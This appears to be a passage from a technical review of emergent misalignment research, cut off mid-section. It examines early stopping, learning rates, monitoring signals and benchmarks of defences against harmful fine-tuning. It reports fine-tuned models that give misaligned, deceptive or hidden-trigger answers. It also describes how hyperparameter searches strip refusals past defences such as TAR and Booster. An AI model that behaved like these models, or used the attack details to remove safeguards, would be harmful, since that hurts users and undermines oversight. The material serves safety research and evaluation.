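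At that rate, with the same number of steps, the weights can move at most 3% as far as they could in the default run. The default run therefore seems to have changed the model far more than the task required. However, a gap of 0.56 would probably be significant with 720 completions per model, so GPT-4o would still count as misaligned by the criterion Schreiber and Goldstein used for the open models.

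The size of the reduction is also uncertain. They separately report that GPT-4o's alignment score on the same benchmark was 90.4% after training on secure code and 77.0% after training on insecure code. If these are the same scores expressed as percentages, the original gap was 1.34 points and the lower learning rate removed 58% of it.

They tried only one reduced learning rate. They extrapolated from the open models to estimate that a search over several rates would remove 85–95% of the misalignment, and that checkpoint selection would remove 95–100%.

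### What a safe checkpoint shows

When a p-value is 0.05 or more, a real gap may still exist, and the published p-values give a rough idea of how large it could be. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, a gap of 1.34 with a p-value of 0.205 implies a standard error of about 1.06 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 3.4. Schreiber and Goldstein count this run as unaffected, but the interval includes the 3.06 points that DeepSeek-V3.1 reached in its first run.

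The same problem affects the choice of checkpoints. Qwen3-235B finished its first run with a gap of 1.02 and a p-value below 0.001, so the standard error was at most about 0.31. If the standard error was close to that at earlier checkpoints too, a gap of 0.6, more than half of the final gap, would have passed as safe. Picking the latest checkpoint that passes adds to the problem, because every late checkpoint is another chance for noise to produce a low reading. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would help correct for this.

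A stricter test would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. With a limit of 0.3 points, a checkpoint with a gap of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.25 would fail because its interval reaches 0.59, even though the gap is not significant. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would bring the top of the interval just under 0.3. If the completions are independent, this would take about 6 times as many, or 4,500 per model instead of 720.

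Even a true gap of zero would mean only that insecure code did no more harm than secure code, which also lowered the alignment of some models. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time with no hostile prompt.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether early stopping had prevented misalignment or only hidden it. They gave DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour and counted completions that scored 3 or less as misaligned.

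The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time with prompts labelled "malicious", "evil" and "insecure", compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code version. The early-stopped model had therefore already acquired much of the misbehaviour, even though it appeared safe on ordinary prompts.

DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a more encouraging result. With the "evil" prompt, the rate was 45% for the early-stopped version, 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one. With two prompts that referred to code, the secure-code version was worse than the early-stopped one, at 60–64% versus 36–45%. These prompts seem to expose weaknesses that any fine-tuning on code can cause in this model.

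Other ways of reducing misalignment can leave the same kind of hidden behaviour. Qureshi's account of research by Owain Evans describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model usually behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. An early-stopped model therefore needs testing with prompts that resemble its training data as well as with neutral ones.

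### Whether these models were overtrained

Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining, by which they mean training that continues after the model has nearly learned the task. Their runs made a single pass over the data, so every step used examples the model hadn't seen before. The word usually suggests many passes over the same data, after which a model has memorised its examples and does worse on new ones.

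At step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen 1,024 examples, or 19% of the data. One could equally say the dataset was about five times as large as the task required. The advice would then be to use fewer examples, which is possible even with a service that provides no checkpoints.

Betley and colleagues compared emergent misalignment to grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Schreiber and Goldstein see the delay between task learning and misalignment as support for that analogy. But grokking typically takes many repetitions of a small dataset, and a model that sees each example only once has little opportunity to memorise them first. The resemblance is therefore only in the order of events.

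The delay also depends on how one measures the task. The code-security score measures whether the model writes insecure code, and it can level off while the model is still getting better at predicting the training responses. If the later examples teach the model something more, such as the apparent intent behind the code, misalignment may follow from learning the data well. This would fit the results of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, who found no strong runs with better alignment at similar or lower training loss. Plotting the gap in the code runs against training loss as well as task progress would help separate the two explanations.

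Which examples the model sees before a checkpoint may also matter. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% subset of the bad data can produce a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% subset produces only 20%. If the most influential examples come late in a run, misalignment will appear late. This could be one reason why Qwen3-235B's latest safe step was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other, although noise in the test could also explain the difference.

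Because of the learning-rate schedule, a developer who wants to reproduce the result also needs to save and test checkpoints from a full-length run rather than plan an 8-step run.

### Bad advice misaligns models earlier

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, and early stopping worked much less well. All 12 became misaligned on the alignment benchmark. On average, the latest safe checkpoint came after only 38.6% of the total fall in training loss, and no model had a safe checkpoint at 90% or more. The highest figure was 72.4%, for GPT-OSS-120B, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint.

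The 38.6% isn't directly comparable with the 93% for insecure code, because one measures training loss and the other performance on the task. Step numbers are a fairer comparison, and the latest safe steps were between 1 and 4 for medical advice and between 8 and 36 for insecure code. Misalignment clearly appeared earlier with medical advice, whatever the best measure of progress. If the batch size was again 128, the models had seen at most 512 medical examples by their latest safe step.

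These results also make the size threshold less useful in practice, because small models weren't safe from this kind of data. Medical advice misaligned Qwen3-4B and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, among others, although size still correlated with how much alignment a model lost (r = 0.90).

Schreiber and Goldstein point out that medical advice overlaps with their benchmark, whose questions cover harm and human safety. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore be the trained behaviour itself, which early stopping can't prevent without also keeping the model from learning the task. The overlap probably doesn't explain all of the misalignment, since other teams have found that training on bad medical advice produces misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

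Misalignment also rose sharply as soon as training began when Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. This model is smaller than any that insecure code misaligned in the checkpoint runs. The medical and financial results suggest that misalignment appears late specifically with insecure code, or with data equally unrelated to the test questions. If so, early stopping is most useful when the training data are least related to the behaviour a developer is worried about.

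The training method can also change when misalignment appears. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025), ordinary fine-tuning produced misalignment in far fewer steps than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. Steps of the two methods aren't equivalent, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer for the same amount of learning.

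### When misalignment returns after a defence

A defence can delay misalignment beyond the end of a short run. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice for one epoch, and its misalignment rate reached 40%. They then added their penalty on internal features linked to misalignment to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the task + λ × penalty

The parameter λ sets the strength of the defence. After one epoch, the misalignment rate was 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but 12% of the answers at the higher setting were incoherent.

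Misalignment gradually returned when the team trained for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. With λ at 3,000, the misalignment rate was about 32% after two epochs. The longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule, which complicates comparison with the one-epoch results. But the schedule can't explain the rise within a long run, because the learning rate was constant throughout.

The penalty stayed close to zero during these runs, so the model had not simply reactivated the blocked features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had applied the penalty at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers, and the later layers might have learned to get around it. To test this, they froze the later layers, but misalignment still returned.

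Next, as the misaligned model generated each token, they replaced its internal state at layer 20 with the original model's. Misalignment fell to 0% with no incoherent answers, so the signal causing it must already have been present at layer 20, in features that the penalty didn't cover. When they searched the misaligned model for such features and blocked them too, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer runs.

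The training data evidently kept pushing the model towards misalignment, and with further steps it became misaligned by another route. A defence tested after only one epoch could succeed just because the run was short. Measuring the misalignment rate at several checkpoints, including some well beyond the planned end of training, would show whether the rate has levelled off or is still rising.

### The order in which behaviours change

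Misaligned behaviours do not necessarily appear together. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested their models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Of the runs trained on insecure code, 13 showed a significant loss of truthfulness, while 7 showed a gap on the alignment benchmark. The loss of truthfulness also tracked task learning more closely than the alignment gap did.

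In 11 of those 13 runs, early stopping avoided the loss of truthfulness with an average of 99% of the task learned. It failed in the other two. In one, the second DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, the latest checkpoint without a significant loss was at step 3, when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task. The same run counted as safe on the alignment benchmark until step 36, so a developer who checked only alignment would have kept a model that had been less truthful for most of its training.

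Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that some models learn a broad tendency, such as being deceptive, at the same time as the task, while others learn the task first and generalise later. They regard these as two ends of a range. The pattern can vary between runs of the same model, since the first DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run stayed truthful until step 20, by which time it had fully learned the task.

Hallucination, in which a model invents false information, may be an even earlier sign of misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and maths data with varying degrees of misalignment, and scored hallucination and malicious behaviour at every checkpoint. On the medical data, hallucination rose sharply about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour appeared. Hallucination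 also rose on the maths data, but malicious behaviour never appeared.

The team proposes hallucination as an early warning for medical fine-tuning. The maths result shows how often such a warning might be false. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* adds to the doubt, noting that hallucination increases with any amount of fine-tuning, benign or malicious. When a model is trained on wrong medical answers, early hallucination may also be little more than the model learning its task, which is to make false medical claims. To be a useful warning, hallucination would have to rise faster than in a control model trained on correct answers.

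The OpenAI researchers used that kind of control for insecure code, subtracting the secure-code model's scores. They also varied the proportion of incorrect code in the training data. As the proportion increased, the tendency to write vulnerable code rose above its normal level slightly before the broader misbehaviour did. The order in which these behaviours appear as bad data increases may differ from their order within a single run, but it agrees with the checkpoint results for insecure code.

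Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the change in a model's behaviour during emergent misalignment into phases. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, changes in style and persona peaked first, while alignment declined last and made up only about 3% of the total change. A model's answers can therefore look very different early in training for reasons that have little to do with values. Researchers relying on a general measure of how much the output has changed would suspect misalignment too soon and learn little about which kind of change had occurred.

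**Internal signals.** Generating and judging hundreds of answers at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for signals inside the model that take less to measure. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the model's activations to track seven traits, including harmlessness, arguing that standard training signals can fail to reveal emergent misalignment.

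For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each with 30 questions. This gave 150 sets of activations on each side. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a standard length, is the direction that represents the trait:

direction = (average with trait − average without trait) ÷ length of that difference

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* treats movement along seven directions during fine-tuning as a warning of emergent misalignment. The researchers selected and refined the prompts by hand, so the choice of prompts could affect the result. The paper's appendix examines this sensitivity.

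A signal from the weights has proved less dependable. Turner and colleagues had reported that the path of a small LoRA adapter turns sharply at about the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues looked for the same turn. If v is the adapter's vector of weights at a given step, they compared the change back to its position 5 steps earlier with the change forward to its position 5 steps later:

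cosine similarity of (v five steps earlier − v now) and (v five steps later − v now)

A similarity of −1 means the adapter is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed direction. The similarity peaked suddenly at about step 200 in the first phase of training on risky advice, but the peak didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment and didn't recur during later training on safe advice and then on risky advice again. In those later phases, the similarity rose and fell in waves whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so on this evidence a developer can't use the similarity to decide when to stop training.

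## Comparisons at equal training loss

Within a single run, the training loss, the number of steps and the distance the weights have moved all change together, so checkpoints from one run can't show which of them drives misalignment. Comparing different runs at the same training loss helps separate their effects. It tests whether the learning rate, number of epochs and schedule affect misalignment mainly through how well the model fits the narrow data. If so, a low learning rate protects a model only by making it learn less, and no choice of these settings will teach it the bad data without the wider misbehaviour.

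### What an equal-loss comparison controls for

Suppose a run at a low learning rate ends with a training loss of 1.2 and a misalignment rate of 10%, while a run at a high learning rate ends with a loss of 0.8 and a misalignment rate of 30%. The second run also fit the training data more closely, so comparing the final models can't show whether the learning rate has an effect of its own. To test this, the experimenter can measure misalignment at the checkpoint where the second run's loss was 1.2. A rate of 10% there would mean that the higher learning rate increased misalignment only by making the model fit the data more closely, while a rate of 20% would mean that it also had a separate effect.

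For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These controls isolate the effect of the bad answers, but they don't equalise how well the models fitted those answers.

Training loss is also an imperfect measure of learning. It averages over every token in the responses, and most tokens in a piece of bad advice are ordinary words. When a run repeats its data, the loss can fall because the model is memorising examples. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, because some text is easier to predict. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that even language models with equal pretraining loss on the same data can perform differently on later tasks, especially when the loss is close to its minimum.

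In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) propose choosing settings by task accuracy instead. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on ordinary tasks for five epochs. Accuracy rose throughout for nearly all models and tasks, but harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. In both 8-billion-parameter models, harmfulness ended close to its starting level.

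Some of the early harm may have been a measurement error, because the automated judge often marked meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe. Still, the results give little reason to expect that models that fit benign data better will be more harmful. The loss hypothesis is more plausible for emergent misalignment, where the training examples are bad.

### Misalignment rises as the loss falls

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Phi-4 with LoRA. Their training data included insecure code and bad medical, financial and car-maintenance advice. They also built two datasets from a public archive of chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted.

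Judge models scored answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, coherence and harmlessness, and the team mostly studied the alignment and harmlessness scores. Under the harmlessness prompt, gibberish alone did not count as harmful, so a model whose answers no longer make sense can still get a high harmlessness score.

In most cases, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the falling loss:

score ≈ a + b × log(loss)

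Here b is positive, so the score drops as the loss drops. If halving the loss from 2.0 to 1.0 lowers the score by 10 points, halving it again to 0.5 lowers the score by another 10. In some cases, such as Phi-4 on financial advice, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. In a presentation of the work, Zhang and colleagues note that the scores fluctuate more when the loss is small. In that range, the loss is a poor guide to differences between models.

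Both chemistry datasets also caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Fitting narrow data may therefore make a model somewhat less aligned even when the answers are good.

The relationship between training loss and misalignment doesn't establish the hypothesis on its own. Runs with lower loss have usually also taken more or larger steps, so a plot of misalignment against how far the weights moved might look similar.

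### Changing the learning-rate schedule

For a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They hoped that some schedules would produce different weight changes that fit the same data but cause less misalignment elsewhere.

One group used cosine schedules, in which the learning rate rises during a warm-up and then falls along a smooth curve, with or without later jumps back up. The warm-up lasted 5, 30 or 80 of about 300 steps. The other group used cyclic schedules, in which the rate repeatedly rises and falls, with peaks that stay the same or shrink.

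The team then looked for pairs of runs in which run A had both a lower loss and a better score than run B. The Max Score Difference is the largest such advantage:

Max Score Difference = largest value of (score of A − score of B), where loss of A < loss of B

A large value could mean that one schedule led to a better solution. The table gives the results for three sets of questions, with the correlation between loss and score across the runs. A positive correlation means that models with lower loss tended to have worse scores.

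| Questions | Harmlessness: Max Score Difference | Harmlessness: correlation | Alignment: Max Score Difference | Alignment: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 24 | 17.04 | 0.83 | 16.06 | 0.83 |
| Harmfulness, 24 | 15.72 | 0.45 | 14.43 | 0.44 |
| Harmfulness, 100 | 4.92 | 0.57 | 4.09 | 0.68 |
| Harmfulness, 320 | 2.14 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| General user questions, 200 | 4.05 | 0.51 | 4.13 | 0.51 |

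The 17-point advantage on the original questions comes from 24 questions, which are the eight from the first emergent misalignment experiment, each in three formats. With so few questions, one run can easily beat another by chance, and the Max Score Difference exaggerates the effect of chance by selecting the pair of runs with the largest gap. The fall from 17.04 to 2.14 also involves a change of question set. The fairer comparison is within the harmfulness questions, where the difference fell from 15.72 to 2.14 as the number of questions rose from 24 to 320. Most of the apparent advantage on small question sets was therefore noise.

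This doesn't prove that the schedule has no effect at equal loss. A difference of 2 points is small on a scale of 100, but the runs may not have differed much on these questions anyway. Their average harmlessness score was only 22, so every schedule had produced a badly misaligned model with little room to get worse. The correlations also suggest that the runs differed little. They are fairly similar for the original questions and the full harmfulness set, so the scatter around the trend makes up a similar share of the variation in both. If that scatter is much smaller on the harmfulness questions, the total variation probably is too.

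The definition can also exclude a useful result. If run A scores 10 points higher than run B but has a loss of 0.51 rather than 0.50, the pair doesn't count, even though most developers would accept the slightly worse fit.

The runs also weren't very different from one another. Cyclic runs at the same learning rate had almost identical loss curves, and the cosine runs converged despite early differences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the schedules may all have led to the same solution, or to different solutions that cause the same problem.

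The published loss curves cover learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the higher rate usually produced both lower loss and worse alignment scores, the two would correlate even if the learning rate itself worsened the scores somewhat. The correlation of 0.84 on the 320 harmfulness questions means that loss statistically accounts for about 71% of the variation in alignment scores. On the general user questions, which are closest to ordinary use, it accounts for only about 26%. Noise, the schedule or both may explain much of the rest.

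### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why changing the schedule might not help. A model could fit the financial data by learning to give bad advice only about money or by learning to give bad advice in general. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach.

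A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights reduces the loss a lot, and stable if small disturbances to the weights barely raise the loss. Training tends to favour efficient solutions because gradient descent follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and stable ones because noisy updates are more likely to knock a model out of an unstable solution. If the broad solution is both more efficient and more stable, a cosine schedule and a cyclic one should both lead to it, but at different speeds.

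On this view, a developer has to change what training minimises. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) investigates a defence that, like Ustaomeroglu and Qu's, adds a penalty to the training loss. Here, though, the penalty is the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved. A broad change could then incur a larger penalty than a narrow one, whatever the schedule.

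Broad misalignment can be uneven, however. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on each combination of subject and task in its data. Misalignment spread easily across subjects but was usually strongest when the test questions involved the same task as the training data, such as tutoring. There may be many solutions of intermediate breadth, and comparing one narrow solution with one general one can't show whether training settings affect which of these intermediate solutions a model learns.

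### Evidence that the learning rate matters at equal loss

The clearest counter-evidence comes from research on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, on a dataset of assistant conversations. They tested a range of learning rates and held each constant after a warm-up so that the schedule couldn't explain the results. At the same training loss, models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability.

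They base their explanation on measurements of how far the model's internal representations had rotated away from the original model's. The drift from a single step grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly.

For example, suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and causes 1 unit of drift, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.16 and causes 2 units. Lowering the loss by 0.8 takes eight small steps, with 8 units of drift, or five long steps, with 10 units. The two models reach the same training loss, but the one trained with long steps has drifted further from its original representations.

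If emergent misalignment is partly a loss of earlier safety training, as Zhang and colleagues consider possible, it might respond in the same way. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* gives this some support. Most of the decline in earlier abilities, including the sharp drop at high learning rates, came from tests that require written answers, among them the safety benchmarks WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. But those comparisons were not at equal loss, and neither paper tested models trained on bad advice.

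Rofin and colleagues also found that most of the difference in drift between learning rates arose early in training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reaches a compatible result from theory. It derives a limit on the forgetting caused by each step, which is proportional to:

learning rate × √(current training loss)

To keep this limit steady, the learning rate should start low and rise as the loss falls, which is the opposite of most schedules. In the financial-advice experiment, the cosine schedules with an 80-step warm-up came closest, but they still lowered the rate after the warm-up.

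*RL's Razor* (2025) proposes KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, as a predictor of forgetting. Among models with similar performance on that task, those with higher KL divergence forgot more. This held for both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Runs at equal training loss can have different KL divergences, so recording both would show which better predicts misalignment.

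The forgetting results and the efficiency argument lead to different expectations about low learning rates. If misalignment is a kind of forgetting, a model trained at a low learning rate should be better aligned than one trained at a high rate to the same loss. But if the broad solution needs the smallest change to the weights, training at a low rate that stays close to the original model should be just as likely to reach it.

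### The apparent conflict with the checkpoint results

Schreiber and Goldstein found that task learning on insecure code had an average correlation of only 0.07 with alignment, compared with 0.62 with truthfulness. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that misalignment rose steadily as the model fitted its training data.

The two teams' results may differ partly because they measured learning differently. Schreiber and Goldstein's code-security score can level off before the training loss does, so misalignment after that point may track the loss but not progress on the task.

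The levelling off of task progress probably can't explain such a low correlation by itself. If task progress at eight checkpoints were 60, 93, 96, 97, 98, 99, 100 and 100%, while the alignment gap grew through 0, 0, 0.8, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0 points, the correlation would still be about 0.67. But only 7 of the 23 open-model runs ended with significant misalignment. If the published average covers all 23 runs, and those 7 had correlations near 0.67 while the other 16 had correlations near zero, the average would be about 0.2. Noise in the scores at each checkpoint could lower it further.

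The data also differed. Zhang and colleagues tested schedules only on financial advice, while the low correlation comes from insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, which is closer to what the loss hypothesis predicts.

Insecure code may also misalign models in a different way. Li and colleagues extracted a direction linked to misalignment from the internal activations of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct after training on each dataset. The directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

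The checkpoint correlations measure changes within a run, while the schedule test compares different runs, so models that end with a lower loss can be more misaligned on average even if misalignment changes later than the loss within each run.

A logarithmic relationship between alignment and training loss also delays some of the decline in alignment within a run. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.1, about 36% of the decline comes during the last tenth of the fall in loss, compared with about 14% if the loss falls only from 2.0 to 1.0. This could make misalignment seem to appear late, but it can't explain a gap that stays near zero until the model has learned 93% of the task.

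### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would be to train one model separately on insecure code and on medical advice. Qwen3-235B is a good candidate because both datasets misaligned it. The training runs on each dataset would use several constant learning rates, spanning at least a factor of 30, with several seeds and matching controls trained on good answers.

The slowest runs would need many more steps to reach the same loss. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, a third epoch at a lower learning rate did not fully recover the gains from two epochs at higher rates. The datasets should therefore be large enough that no run has to repeat examples. Repetition would let the slow runs lower their loss by memorisation.

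At frequent checkpoints, the experimenter would measure the loss on held-out examples of the narrow data, the task score, the KL divergence from the original model, and misalignment on several hundred questions unrelated to either dataset. The main result would be a plot of misalignment against held-out loss, with one curve for each learning rate.

If the loss hypothesis is right, the curves will overlap within a margin set in advance. If high learning rates do extra damage, their curves will show more misalignment at the same loss. If misalignment keeps rising after the held-out loss levels off, that would support the view that it comes from continued training rather than a better fit. The curves might also overlap for medical advice but separate for insecure code, which would mean the two teams' results differ because of the data.

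## Searches over many settings: comparing defences against harmful fine-tuning

A defence against harmful fine-tuning tries to keep a model refusing harmful requests when someone trains it further. Some defences change the model before release so that later training does less damage, and others change the fine-tuning process itself. To test a defence, researchers fine-tune the defended model on harmful data and measure how often it still refuses. If this training is weak, the model may keep refusing even if the defence doesn't work.

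### Defences that look strong because the test is weak

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a defence called PATCHER and compares it with earlier ones on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The researchers gave each copy of the model either ordinary safety training or one of the defences, then fine-tuned it on harmful data. The table shows the average harmfulness rate across three benchmarks after rank-32 LoRA training.

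| | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| Vaccine | 16.5% | 78.7% |
| Booster | 0.4% | 62.7% |
| PATCHER | 0.7% | 61.0% |

At the lower rate, Booster and PATCHER score almost perfectly, but so does the model with no special defence. Fine-tuning at this rate barely affected refusals, as expected from LoRA at such a low learning rate. At the higher rate, both defences lowered harmfulness by only 5 to 7 points. A paper that reported only PATCHER's 0.7% at the lower rate would mislead readers about its strength. A defended model's score therefore means little without the undefended model's score from the same run.

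### Average-case and worst-case claims

Let H(s) be the harmfulness of a defended model after fine-tuning with settings s. Two different claims about a defence rest on different summaries of H:

average case = average of H(s) over the settings that ordinary users choose

worst case = largest H(s) over all settings that leave the model useful

A company whose customers fine-tune on their own data without meaning harm needs to know how well a defence works on average across settings. For a model with downloadable weights, the worst case matters, because a hostile user can choose any settings and keep the most harmful result. A single test run supports a claim about the average case only if its settings are typical, and a claim about the worst case only if no other settings do more damage.

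A search over many settings gets closer to the worst case, but the worst result it finds is only a lower limit on the possible harm. If a defence fails at 5% of settings, 40 random draws would miss all the failing settings with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If it fails at 1%, that probability is 67%. A search can therefore disprove a claim about the worst case, but a defence that passes may still fail at settings the search didn't try.

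Claims that a defence resists harmful fine-tuning have often failed when other teams checked them. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by outside teams, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. *TAMPERBENCH* also cites *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) for cases in which unreliable testing led to conclusions that were later contested or overturned.

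### The search in TamperBench

TamperBench is a benchmark and software toolkit that searches for damaging settings separately for each model and each type of fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues used it on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released with defences built in. They tested nine ways of modifying a model, eight of which fine-tune it on harmful or ordinary data.

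The toolkit ran 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning method, using Bayesian optimisation to pick promising settings based on the results of earlier trials. It sampled learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ on a log-uniform scale, so each tenfold range was equally likely to be chosen before any results could guide the search. Uniform sampling would have put about 90% of those initial trials above 10⁻⁴. The search also varied the maximum number of steps (from 16 to 1,024), the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template and the LoRA rank.

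With a constant learning rate, the maximum distance a weight can move is 64,000 times as large at the top of these ranges as at the bottom. The batch size stayed at 16 per processor, so the search can't show the separate effect of batch size. The number of epochs was set to one, but 1,024 steps of 16 examples make about 12 passes over the 1,350 training examples. The step setting presumably overrides the epoch setting, as it does in much training software.

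After each trial, the toolkit measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 based on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. It measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Hossain and colleagues discarded any run that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, then reported the most harmful run that remained.

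Without this limit, the search can select a badly damaged model. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18% in the most harmful run with full-weight training. Such a model may readily agree to harmful requests, but its answers would probably be of little use.

The limit works less well for models with low scores. An undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 45% on MMLU-Pro, so a run can lose 4.5 points and still qualify, while chance error in a 560-question score is about 2 points. A defended version that starts at 18% can lose only 1.8 points, so chance has more influence over which of its runs qualify.

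The search also optimises only for harmfulness, and the researchers apply the ability limit afterwards. Later trials may therefore cluster around settings that damage the model too much to count, leaving fewer than 40 useful trials. This would make the reported worst case too low. Picking the highest of many noisy scores biases it upwards, so the reported figure could be too low or too high.

### How models and defences ranked

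All 21 models scored above 0.74 in at least one test. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90, and the averages over all harmful methods were between 0.82 and 0.85. These differences are too small to rank the models with much confidence.

Smaller models often scored lower, mainly because they wrote worse answers. The average score for harmful methods was 0.76 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base and 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base, although the two models refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%). Post-training had no consistent effect on resistance. It lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 0.84 to 0.76, but post-trained Llama models generally ended up slightly more harmful than their base versions.

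Most of the released defences made no clear difference. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful prompts in a way that prevents detailed answers, averaged 0.85 on harmful methods, the same as undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR, which trains a model against simulated harmful fine-tuning, lowered the highest score by 0.12, but it had also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any harmful fine-tuning. Part of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 24%.

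TAR's benefit also depends on the scorer. When the scorer was a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT's scores, TAR's average score on harmful methods was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR's refusal rate after harmful fine-tuning was 38%, compared with 10% for the undefended model. TAR therefore seems to preserve some refusals, but with a large loss of ability.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven changed the average for harmful methods by no more than 0.04. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that their MMLU-Pro scores fell below 10%, yet harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or higher. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

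These defences used the settings from their original papers, which may not suit other models. Comparing a tuned attack with an untuned defence could make the defence look worse than it is. Hossain and colleagues therefore also searched for better settings for two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. Booster trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect.

They tuned both against a weakened form of harmful fine-tuning, limited to 64 steps on data with only 2% harmful examples. Against this weaker attack, tuning cut Booster's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration still scored at least 0.82.

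Booster can therefore work against a small amount of harmful data in a short run, and a paper that tested only such runs could accurately report a large benefit. The weakened version had both fewer steps and far fewer harmful examples, so the comparison doesn't show which limit matters more. Retuning a defence didn't extend its protection to stronger training in this comparison.

### Testing PATCHER away from its training settings

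The PATCHER researchers started from the idea that earlier defences simulate too little harmful training. Their method alternates between two stages. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model to give safe answers both as it is and with δ added to its weights:

loss = ½ × loss on safe answers at θ + δ, plus ½ × loss on safe answers at θ

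Calculating a new δ for every update would be very expensive, so PATCHER reuses each one for 1,000 steps.

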